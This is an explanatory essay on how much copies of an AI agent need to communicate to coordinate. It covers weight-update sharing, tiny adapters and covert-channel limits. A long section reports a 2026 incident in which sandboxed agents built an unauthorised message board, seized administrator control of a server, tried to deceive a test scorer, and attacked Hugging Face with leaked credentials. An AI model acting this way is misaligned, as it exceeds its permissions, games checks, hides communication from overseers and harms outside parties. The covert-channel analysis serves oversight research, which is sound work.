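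Anthropic has since given more cautious advice. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) summarises January 2026 guidance in which the company warned that most developers don't need teams and that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent. The Korean blog post *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77* (panicdev, 2026) quotes a passage about developers who spent months building elaborate teams and then found that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. The warning is somewhat more credible because it goes against Anthropic's interest in selling tokens.

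Teams can save money if the subagents run a cheaper model. The website claudefa.st relays Anthropic's figures for a BrowseComp test in which each problem required reading about 31 million tokens. A Claude Fable 5 lead with Claude Sonnet 5 workers scored 86.8% at $18.53 per problem, compared with 90.8% at $40.56 without the cheaper workers. On an easier set of problems, dividing the work was not worthwhile. Copies of one model can't save money this way, since they all cost the same per token.

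In its 2025 account, Anthropic says teams are poorly suited to work where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and that most coding has less work that can be divided among agents than research does. Its subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they were searching. If one subagent found something that made the other searches pointless, the others still kept going until the whole batch had finished.

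## Passing on what one copy has learned: model updates and their size

The agents in these teams shared what they learned in words, and every recipient had to use tokens to read them. Copies of one model can also share what they learn without putting it into words, because they have the same weights. When training changes one copy's weights, that copy can send the changes to the others, which add them to their own weights. These messages can be very large. For a model with 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), an update that changes every parameter takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, as much as the model itself.

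Copies of a model already exchange updates like this when developers train it on many machines. In the conventional method, each machine has a copy of the model and its own batch of text. Each machine calculates how the weights should change to predict its text better, and the machines average these changes before taking the next step. This keeps the copies identical, but they have to exchange a full update at every step, and a large training run has hundreds of thousands of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

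### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the communication by letting the copies drift apart between exchanges. DiLoCo is short for Distributed Low-Communication, and one round of it goes as follows:

1. Each of k workers starts with the same weights, θ, and has its own share of the training text.
2. Each worker trains alone for several hundred steps and ends up with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
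3. Each worker sends the difference between its old and new weights, which combines all those steps into one update.
4. The system averages the differences: Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ).
5. It uses the average to adjust the shared weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the result to every worker for the next round.

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps instead of every step, which cut communication by a factor of 500. The run had 128 rounds, so at two bytes per parameter each worker would have sent about 300 MB per round and 38 GB in all.

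Douillard and colleagues measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each point in a text, so lower is better. The eight workers reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training on the same amount of text and 16.23 for a single worker that saw an eighth as much. Pooling what the workers had learned reduced the uncertainty about each token from 4.02 bits to 3.91. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse.

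Douillard and colleagues also gave each worker a different type of text, and the result was about as good as when they divided the text at random. Averaging can therefore combine lessons from copies with different experiences, at least when the lessons are many small improvements in prediction. Perplexity doesn't show whether a fact that only one worker saw survives being averaged with seven updates that don't contain it.

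In the earlier example of written reports, each of 1,000 copies had to read 1,000 findings, but a DiLoCo worker can receive a single averaged update however many other workers there are. However, according to Epoch AI, going from one worker to eight in later experiments lowered quality as much as losing a third of the computing power would. By simple extrapolation, 10,000 workers might need six times as much computing as centralized training to get the same result.

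### From 2023 to the largest internet runs

The original DiLoCo reduced the total data sent, but the workers still sent it all at once, which required a fast link. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. Epoch AI estimates that this, combined with rounding each number to four bits, reduces the required bandwidth about 100-fold.

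Workers in both versions still had to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program that waits only for a minimum number of workers. It merges their fragments, giving more weight to workers that have processed more text, and leaves out offline workers. A worker that returns gets the current fragments and resumes training. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while conventional training needed 198. In real training runs, the models averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

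Other groups have trained models over the public internet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model with up to 20 participants per round, who could join or leave freely. Each participant trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates.

They compressed the updates by sending only the biggest changes. From every 4,096 parameters, a participant selected the 64 with the largest changes and sent 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. That comes to 896 bits per 4,096 parameters, or 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32. The full update shrank from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Participants kept a record of what they had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes, so a small change could still get through if it kept recurring. (At the upload speed that Lidin and colleagues assume, 2 GB would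 take over two minutes, so the 70 seconds suggests that the links were faster.)

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, but Meta had trained it on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 is a modest achievement.

Some projects report even larger models. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, describes a variant called DiLoCoX, whose developers say it can train a 107-billion-parameter model over slow links. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, claims the largest training run over the open internet, with 100 billion parameters, though this is the developer's own claim about an early run. Orion's machines also communicate differently. Each holds one part of the model, so they pass along half-finished calculations instead of sharing what separate copies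 have learned.

These runs are still far smaller than the leading companies' runs. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest conventional ones. Covenant-72B is in the same range as those internet runs, at about 5 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

### How large is one lesson?

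A copy that has learned one new skill doesn't usually need to send a full update. It can send a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 has a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows, which together contain only 65,536. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, note that even a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 3 million parameters. They developed a much smaller kind, which they call TinyLoRA. For a model of about 8 billion parameters, the sizes compare as follows:

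| What a copy sends | Size | Relative to the written lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Full update, two bytes per parameter | 16 GB | 1,300,000 times |
| Full update, compressed as Lidin and colleagues did | 220 MB | 18,000 times |
| Rank-8 adapter | 48 MB | 4,000 times |
| Rank-1 adapter | 6 MB | 500 times |
| Written lesson of 2,000 words | 12 KB | 1 |
| TinyLoRA update with 13 parameters | 26 bytes | 1/460 |

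These are file sizes, which can be much larger than the information in the lesson. The written lesson would compress to about 1.5 KB. Lidin and colleagues' model learned well even though each participant sent fewer than 2% of its changes in each round.

Any model can read a written lesson, but the lesson must be in a copy's context each time the copy needs it. A weight update such as an adapter stays in place once a copy has loaded it, and it can convey a skill that nobody knows how to describe. An adapter works only on the weights it was made to correct, but copies of one model all have the same weights. Copies can also pass on some skills as programs in shared files.

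### Thirteen parameters

The 26-byte update is the strongest counterexample to the claim that joint adaptation requires a lot of communication. If copies could pass on most of what they learn in 208 bits, adapting together would take hardly more communication than triggering an action at the same moment.

TinyLoRA works by leaving out everything the receiver can work out for itself. Its correction to each weight matrix is

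W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v₁₃P₁₃)Vᵀ

The receiver already has W, so it can calculate U, Σ and V, which describe the strongest patterns in W. It can also generate the same random P matrices as the sender from an agreed seed. Only the 13 numbers v₁ to v₁₃ come from training, and every layer of the model uses the same 13. The shared random matrices resemble the numbered lists of random options in Cuff and colleagues' proofs.

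However, the copies must prepare exactly the same list, because the same 13 numbers would produce a different update if a receiver calculated different patterns. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) took care that U, Σ, V and the random matrices did not depend on the type of processor, and stored the patterns with each adapter.

Morris and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters (given as 8 billion in the abstract), scored 91% with 13 trained parameters.

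The size of the gain is less certain, because the paper gives two starting scores. In the text, the model starts at 76%, so it gains 15 percentage points. In a table of results after training on harder problems, it starts at 88.2% and reaches 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. Morris and colleagues took the table's starting scores from an earlier paper, so different prompts or scoring could explain the difference. The 76% in the text could also be a mistake, since 76.0% is the table's starting score for the smaller 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

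Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised the average score on the six mathematics tests in the table from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%, so the small update achieved about two thirds of the full gain. That fraction is uncertain, because more than half of the ten-point rise comes from two small sets of competition problems, one with only 30 questions.

Kulkarni and colleagues tried tiny updates on ten models and got weaker results. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B (the model before instruction training) gained 6.9 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems with four parameters and the same training method, about a quarter of the 28.5 points it gained from an adapter with 81 million parameters. Base models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families gained at most 1.9 points with up to four parameters. The Instruct models' gains were too small to distinguish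 from noise. Even the large adapter added only 2.9 points to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in Morris and colleagues' main result.

This makes the smaller estimates of the gain more believable but doesn't confirm them. Kulkarni and colleagues' main comparisons stopped at four parameters, and they limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed three or four times as many. If tiny updates help mainly by making a model write longer answers, the lower limit would have hidden some of the benefit.

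### Why 26 bytes can be enough, and what it took to find them

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, partly by giving longer answers. Writing out more steps is known to help with mathematics, and an update of a few numbers may be enough to make a model do this.

The training method fits this explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Since the model wrote all the attempts, training mostly selects among things it can already do. When Morris and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate worked solutions, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They argue that a worked solution contains many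 details irrelevant to the skill, with nothing to mark which ones matter. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, all of it relevant.

Differences between models suggest the same conclusion. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get most of the benefit. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, which barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training. If so, Qwen's score is poor evidence that it learned to reason, though it is good evidence that a very short message can bring out what a receiver already has.

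Finding that message took far more than 26 bytes of information. The model attempted each of the 7,500 problems in the GSM8K training set four times in each of three passes. Those 90,000 attempts gave up to 90,000 bits of right-or-wrong marks and produced a 208-bit (26-byte) update. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries out settings directly. On average, the search matched reinforcement learning's final score after about 2,000 attempts instead of 101,000, though that score was only about one point above the models' starting score.

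Similarly, someone who doesn't know a safe's six-digit combination may have to try up to a million numbers, but once they find it, they can tell a colleague in about 20 bits. One AI copy can do the training, and the others need only the result. A lesson that takes few bits to send may therefore have taken a lot of training to learn.

Some lessons cannot fit into a 26-byte (208-bit) update, however long a copy trains. A hundred random six-digit codes, for example, contain about 2,000 bits, so an update that small could not teach them all to a copy that had never seen them. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and say their results may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing. Their experiment shows that a very small update can be enough when a lesson draws on abilities the receiver already has, but not that copies could share new facts in so few bits.

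### The same data can teach different things

What a message conveys may also depend on how similar the receiver is to the sender. Cloud and co-authors (2025) prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on those numbers, it sometimes picked up the obsession, even though the numbers contained no reference to cats. They called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers have found it in models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google.

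Cloud and co-authors did not find the effect when the teacher and student started from different base models. The numbers seem to pass on the preference only when the receiver's weights resemble the sender's. The cause is disputed, and the 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to the use of low-rank adapters in training. If that is right, a shared starting model may be necessary but not sufficient. The effect is also weak evidence that numbers could pass on detailed findings, since choosing a favourite animal from a list of 32 takes only five bits.

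### Novelty and frequency

The number of bits needed to pass on a lesson depends on how much of it is new to the receiver. If the sender and receiver share a prior that gives the lesson probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to send it.

Training a model from scratch takes far more communication than sending the 26-byte, 13-parameter update. At the average of 16.9 contributors per round, Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken about 5,500 rounds. A participant that stayed for the whole run would have sent about 11 terabytes, some 400 billion times the size of that update. Better compression might narrow the gap, since the minimum the participants needed to send is unknown. But much of the difference arises because the copies that received the small update were already trained instead of starting from random weights.

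The other factor is how often new lessons arise. Suppose each of 1,000 copies learns something every hour and sends it to all the others. If each lesson fits in 26 bytes, every copy receives about 26 KB an hour. If each lesson is a compressed 2,000-word report, every copy receives 1.5 MB, and if each is a rank-8 adapter, 48 GB. Averaging the adapters would cut that to 48 MB, provided the averaged adapter retained the separate lessons.

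Copies working on the same problem will often discover the same thing, so some of those lessons will not be new. Once the copies share a lesson, related lessons can be sent in shorter messages because all the copies already know the first one.

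## The agents' message board at OpenAI, May to July 2026

Copies can exchange weight updates only if a developer has built a system for it, but in 2026 agents at OpenAI improvised a way to exchange text, using a server the company had provided for another purpose. Nearly all of the agents were copies of one model, and investigators recovered most of what they wrote. Their messages give a rough measure of how much copies communicate while pooling discoveries and revising plans over several days.

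OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. Wijk and colleagues published their own report the same month, after six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### From one note to a message board

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with little or no internet access. Many of these sandboxes shared a server from which agents could install software. On 12 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note on the server asking anyone who found the note to upload the file. The next day other agents found similar notes, and over time they added their own.

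A prearranged trigger would not have helped the first agent, because the agent didn't know which other agent had the file, or whether any did. It needed an answer that depended on what the others had.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the board weeks before they removed it. One team observed an agent using it in late May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a test whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents brought the server down. OpenAI replaced it on 6 July with an empty one, which erased the messages. It also withdrew the login that the agents had shared and limited the requests they could make. It took these steps because agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the board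 existed or why the messages mattered.

Cybersecurity tests restarted on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day. They had previously written their notes in files, but now they put the text in directory names, which limited the length of each entry. OpenAI dates the first such entry to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. The two times may be compatible, because the agent that wrote the first message had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create directories, and had made several as tests.

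The new server contained no old messages, but the agents still had whatever they had learned in training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. When OpenAI reviewed past training, it found that agents had occasionally also used improvised channels, and that training had then reinforced that behaviour. The model behind most of the July activity had trained while the earlier board was running. In one of that model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

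Agents also came up with the idea more than once. Wijk and colleagues found that a smaller board had started in another part of the server about five hours before the main one. They mention reports that other companies' agents improvised boards too, but don't say how large those were.

### The problem the agents shared

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used that way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

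OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them had used the main board by 13 July. Of those that later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, about 95% ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborate. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents could write very briefly. The first message on the main board was 47 characters long and consisted of labels for the task, a few words about the obstacle and a request for ideas. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. They suggest that the agents could fill in the rest because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

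The agents could also agree and be wrong, like the groups in Shao's replayed discussions. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag. More discussion could not easily have corrected the agents' mistake, because each agent stopped running once it submitted an answer and so couldn't report its score.

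### How much the agents sent

The main board's record contains about 1.2 million entries, including some 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Files account for most of the entries because agents had to split each one into fragments short enough to fit in one entry. Between 7 and 13 July the average file took 189 fragments.

Neither report gives a rate in bits per second, but the counts allow a rough estimate. The two file fragments that Wijk and colleagues print are each slightly over 200 characters long, and many of the messages they print are of similar length. Assume 200 characters per entry, 8 bits per character (the usual way of storing plain text) and five days of use. The 63,363 messages sent by 13 July then averaged

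63,363 × 200 × 8 / 432,000 ≈ 235 bits per second

The same calculation gives these estimates for each type of entry:

| Type of entry, 7–13 July | Entries | Estimated average, bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 140 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 70 |
| Results | 6,716 | 25 |
| Coordination, such as plans and assignments | 3,810 | 14 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 12 |
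| File fragments | 972,978 | 3,600 |
| Unclassified, probably mostly file fragments | 75,169 | 280 |

The average of 235 bits per second covers only the first three rows. The rate was higher on 11 July, when traffic peaked.

These estimates measure the space the entries took up, which is more than the information in them. Ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, and at that rate the messages would come to only 29 bits per second. The true figure is probably higher, because the agents' abbreviations and task codes are less predictable than ordinary prose. The file fragments use a code that stores six bits per character, which reduces their rate to about 2,700 bits per second.

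These rates are so low that a 300-bit-per-second modem from the 1970s could have carried the messages at their average rate, and a 100-megabit home connection could transfer all five days of file fragments in about 16 seconds.

The agents gained more from exchanging messages for a long time than from exchanging them quickly. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, about 400 an hour. The average over the five days was about 530 an hour, only a third higher. Over those days, the agents built up a collection of results, programs and working conventions that any of them could use.

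The messages total about 12.7 million characters, or 10,600 for each of the 1,200 agents. That is slightly less per agent than in the earlier example, where 1,000 copies each write a 2,000-word report on a finding. But these agents spread their writing over an average of about 53 messages each, so they could respond to what others had found in the meantime.

The agents may have needed to send less than they did, since some of their work duplicated other agents' work. Some of what they sent may also have been unusable. Wijk and colleagues could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files in the full record, and the other 23% appeared incomplete or corrupted.

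### Finding the right message

Every agent had access to the whole board and could post as much as it liked, but the board soon grew too large for any agent to keep up with. On the evening of 9 July, less than a day after the board opened, one agent noted that the list of top-level entries had reached 14 megabytes. At three to four characters per token, reading the list once would take at least 3.5 million tokens.

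The same agent created a directory as a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody posted there. About five hours later, another agent ran into the same problem and had the same idea, apparently independently. This time the practice spread as other agents saw mailboxes and copied them. Wijk and colleagues counted 19,504 entries that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July. They also counted 24,778 messages addressed to particular agents, but they think the true number is much higher.

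With a mailbox, the recipient doesn't have to search the board, but the sender has to know who needs the message. This is difficult when copies don't know what the others know, as in Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks. The agents partly solved the problem by asking questions, which made up 30% of the messages and let the others know what information was missing.

Wijk and colleagues used a model to rate how much each message changed what its readers did, and found that only a few messages had much influence. Kim and colleagues similarly estimated that very little of what their teams wrote helped with the answer. Agents often couldn't tell in advance which messages would be important, so they may not have been able to send only those.

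### Dividing the work

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent joined that had the same task as the board's founder but far more left of the budget that limits how long an agent can work. The founder sent it a compressed file of notes, which showed that another agent had already inspected a piece of the source code, so the newcomer skipped that step. The newcomer then began to coordinate much of the work on the board.

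While active, this coordinator issued about 10% of all assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and about 5% on 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work traceable to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

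The coordinator wanted to organise a broad coalition but noted "too many duplicate efforts". Copies can divide a list of known tasks with very little communication, but these agents were still discovering what the tasks were.

The agents developed short commands to avoid interfering with one another. HOLD meant that other agents should leave something alone, and VETO blocked a proposal. In principle, a veto takes only one bit, because the question is already in the proposal. Each shared resource could also have an owner, the only agent supposed to change it. Coordination messages, including these commands, made up about 5% of the classified messages and logs.

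In one case the commands worked well. The owner of a shared file stopped responding, and the file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. The teammate looked up how long the team had waited in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody vetoed it. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and agreed to hold off. In another case, an agent asked whether it should email the owner of a dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied.

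An agent that sees no veto can't tell whether the others agree or haven't read the proposal. One agent announced a risky step, allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another agent found that somebody had changed a shared repository despite the agent's HOLD, so a job it had planned would run the wrong program.

Any agent could post under another's name. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had posted 429 signed messages. Each signature takes 512 bits, far more than the go-ahead it protects, because it must resist deliberate forgery as well as accidental matches. A signature helps only if the recipient checks it, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking.

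### Experiments that could end an agent's own run

The agents could get some of the information they wanted only if one of them risked its own task. For example, their sandboxes sometimes crashed and restarted without warning, and many agents hoped to use these restarts to their advantage. One agent with little budget left volunteered to provoke a restart in its own sandbox and report back. It never reported back, and its transcript ends just after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned against repeating the test.

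The agents also pooled their observations of unplanned restarts. They first suspected that sandboxes were running out of memory, but dropped the theory when agents with plenty of free memory reported restarts too. Sharing observations could also spread wrong ideas. One agent predicted a wave of restarts from the interval between two earlier waves and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the next wave came much later than predicted.

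The scorer was harder to study, because it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. One agent suggested that others could arrange for a report on the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended. Such a report could help the remaining agents but not its sender, and a malfunction could make the sender fail its task. The agent that proposed the idea prepared a report but deleted it minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk too high for what the others would learn. Other agents went ahead, and on 11 July one of them, with technical help from about half a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

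Recruiters looked for agents to run these experiments, especially ones with little budget left. One agent promised to run a test that would almost certainly make it fail its task if the test went wrong. It then tried to postpone the test by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have agreed, but Wijk and colleagues aren't sure that it ran the test.

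Wijk and colleagues describe this willingness to help as altruism towards peers. But the volunteers often had little to lose, because many had almost used up their budgets or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early, but only after reasoning that its chance of success might already be close to zero.

### The change of target on 11 July

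On 9 July, the board's founder suggested that private data at Hugging Face might contain useful clues. Another agent found working login details on 10 July and posted them. At about 04:40 the next morning, the same agent found a way to read data from the company's servers. A second agent posted a reproduction of the result, and a third set up a place on the board to organise the work.

The share of agents taking part then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 700 participants in all. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

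Many agents changed target at about 06:00 and hundreds more at about noon, rather than all at an agreed moment. Each could contribute on its own, so none had to be sure that all the others would join, unlike the two generals, who must each be sure that the other will attack before attacking.

Most agents also joined without being told to. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to label the reasons 100 agents had for joining in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

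Wijk and colleagues' classifier sorted the work on the board into 56 categories. If every agent had already had these as a fixed list, a cue to switch to one of them would have needed at most log₂ 56, or about 5.8 bits. By the morning of 11 July, the board had been running for more than two days, and at the average rate agents would have posted about 28,000 messages containing 5.7 million characters. The actual totals were probably lower because traffic peaked later that day. Even a tenth of that text, at one bit per character, would contain about 100,000 times as much information as the cue.

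The cue got much of its meaning from the earlier exchange. Through the board, agents had received the login details, learned why others thought the scorer was an obstacle, and seen that a reproduced result was worth acting on. They also knew where to find the files they needed. If 700 unconnected agents had received the same few bits, they would have had a target but no way to reach it.

But an agent could join the attack without having taken part in that exchange. Agents that first found the board during the attack joined very quickly. They could read what others had left, and most of them shared the others' weights and were stuck on the same kind of task. We can't tell from the incident how much each of these factors contributed. An experimenter could find out by showing the reproduced result to new copies, some with the rest of the board and some without it, but Wijk and colleagues had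 no access to the research model that drove most of the attack.

Some agents may have made the same choice because they were alike. But the behaviour of others clearly influenced at least one agent, which recognised that the attack was outside its assignment and continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". A few agents held back, one of them because it judged the activity malicious.

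After the agents changed target, they specialised in different parts of the attack, and coordinators assigned work as new findings came in. This required a steady flow of messages, although a small cue may have been enough to start the attack.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Activity fell, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. But the messages stayed on the server. A new coordinator became active on 13 July, and a later group of agents found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different model found and used material that the earlier ones had left. On 20 July the company disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for the board, and has since announced tighter isolation and closer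 monitoring.

### How much the coordination helped

By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to pass impossible tasks. They had achieved several intermediate goals, which Wijk and colleagues think even very long-lived agents of similar ability could probably not have achieved alone. Some experiments, such as learning about the scorer after an agent's own run had ended, would have been impossible for a single agent. But Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

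Nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without a board, so the board's effect on their progress is unknown. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams often did worse than a single agent even when they communicated. Most of the board's users were stuck on tasks they could not solve, which gave them a strong reason to keep exchanging ideas whether or not it helped. The amount they sent is therefore better evidence of how much communication copies can sustain than of how much they need in order to succeed.

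The traffic counts are more reliable than the accounts of what the agents achieved. Wijk and colleagues tested how complete their records were by trying to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages, and a likely or certain author for 6 more. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication on the server. Agents also exchanged some information elsewhere, including through Hugging Face datasets.

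The accounts of what the agents did are based largely on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and the analysis filled well over a thousand pages. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. It was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An analysis by another developer's model, with people checking a random sample of its findings, would have reduced this concern.

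OpenAI limited the investigation to questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May board and the later activity on OpenAI's own systems. It could remove non-public information from the report, and it withheld details such as the size of agents' budgets. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, these redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. But OpenAI invited them back twice and expanded their data from about 285 transcripts, covering about 30% of the relevant activity, to about 1,300, covering more than 90%.

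## Which channels to close: what a capacity limit prevents

When OpenAI replaced its compromised server on 6 July, the agents lost access to their old messages and faced new restrictions, but they had a new board two days later. Computer scientists have long known that closing one path between programs can leave others open. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to let an untrusted program work on confidential data while ensuring it can't pass the data to anyone else.

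Suppose a customer uses a tax program owned by another company. The program has to read the customer's accounts, and it may secretly send them to its owner. A tax error at least leaves wrong figures as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. The operating system can stop the program from sending its owner messages or leaving files for the owner to collect. But the owner still needs a copy of the bill, and the program could encode some of the customer's data in the amount.

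If a bill can be any whole number of cents up to $10,000, it has a million possible values and can carry about 20 bits. If the program must charge one of eight fixed prices, the bill can carry at most three bits. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill would still let through "a few bits or tens of bits". To remove these, he suggested having the customer work out the bill from published prices. The owner could still refuse the order, but the program would have no influence over the amount.

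That remedy works only if the customer can calculate the bill. Schroeder de Witt considers a customer who can only tell whether a bill looks roughly right, so the program can still adjust the last few digits. People who use AI models are in much the same position, because they usually can't say exactly what a model should have written.

Under Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, the program could call no other program and remember nothing from one run to the next. He thought this impractical, because a program needs the operating system, and other programs may notice even the load it puts on the machine. That load is an example of a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody meant it for communication. Covert channels can be hard to detect, and Lampson doubted that anyone could list all of them in even a moderately complex system. He noted that customers who can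 accept some leakage have the easier option of limiting how much each channel can carry.

### How slow is slow enough?

In 1985 the US Department of Defense put figures on this advice in its computer security standard, the Orange Book. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a covert channel as high-bandwidth if it carries more than 100 bits per second, and considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that, where possible, administrators be able to audit any channel that can carry more than one bit in ten seconds, by recording when a program uses it.

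The upper figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and the department thought a computer that could leak data that fast should not be called secure. The lower figure was a compromise between security and performance, since slowing these channels further often slows the computer for everyone. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, observed that no specific policy justified the figures and argued that the right limit depends on what information could leak.

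He gave two examples. A computer that processes 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each might have a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. An hour of leaking would release less than 0.2% of the images, and an audit would probably discover it, so Gligor considered the threat negligible. Another computer might generate 64-bit encryption keys, each used for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, ten times slower than the acceptable limit, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. For that computer he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

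*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* generalizes this by distinguishing systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information leaks from systems that fail only if information keeps leaking fast enough. A trigger is like the encryption key, and most joint adaptation is like the images. Even at 0.002 bits per second, copies could choose one of eight prepared plans in 25 minutes.

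At the Orange Book's two limits, the messages and updates discussed in earlier sections would take the following times:

| What the copies send | Bits | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
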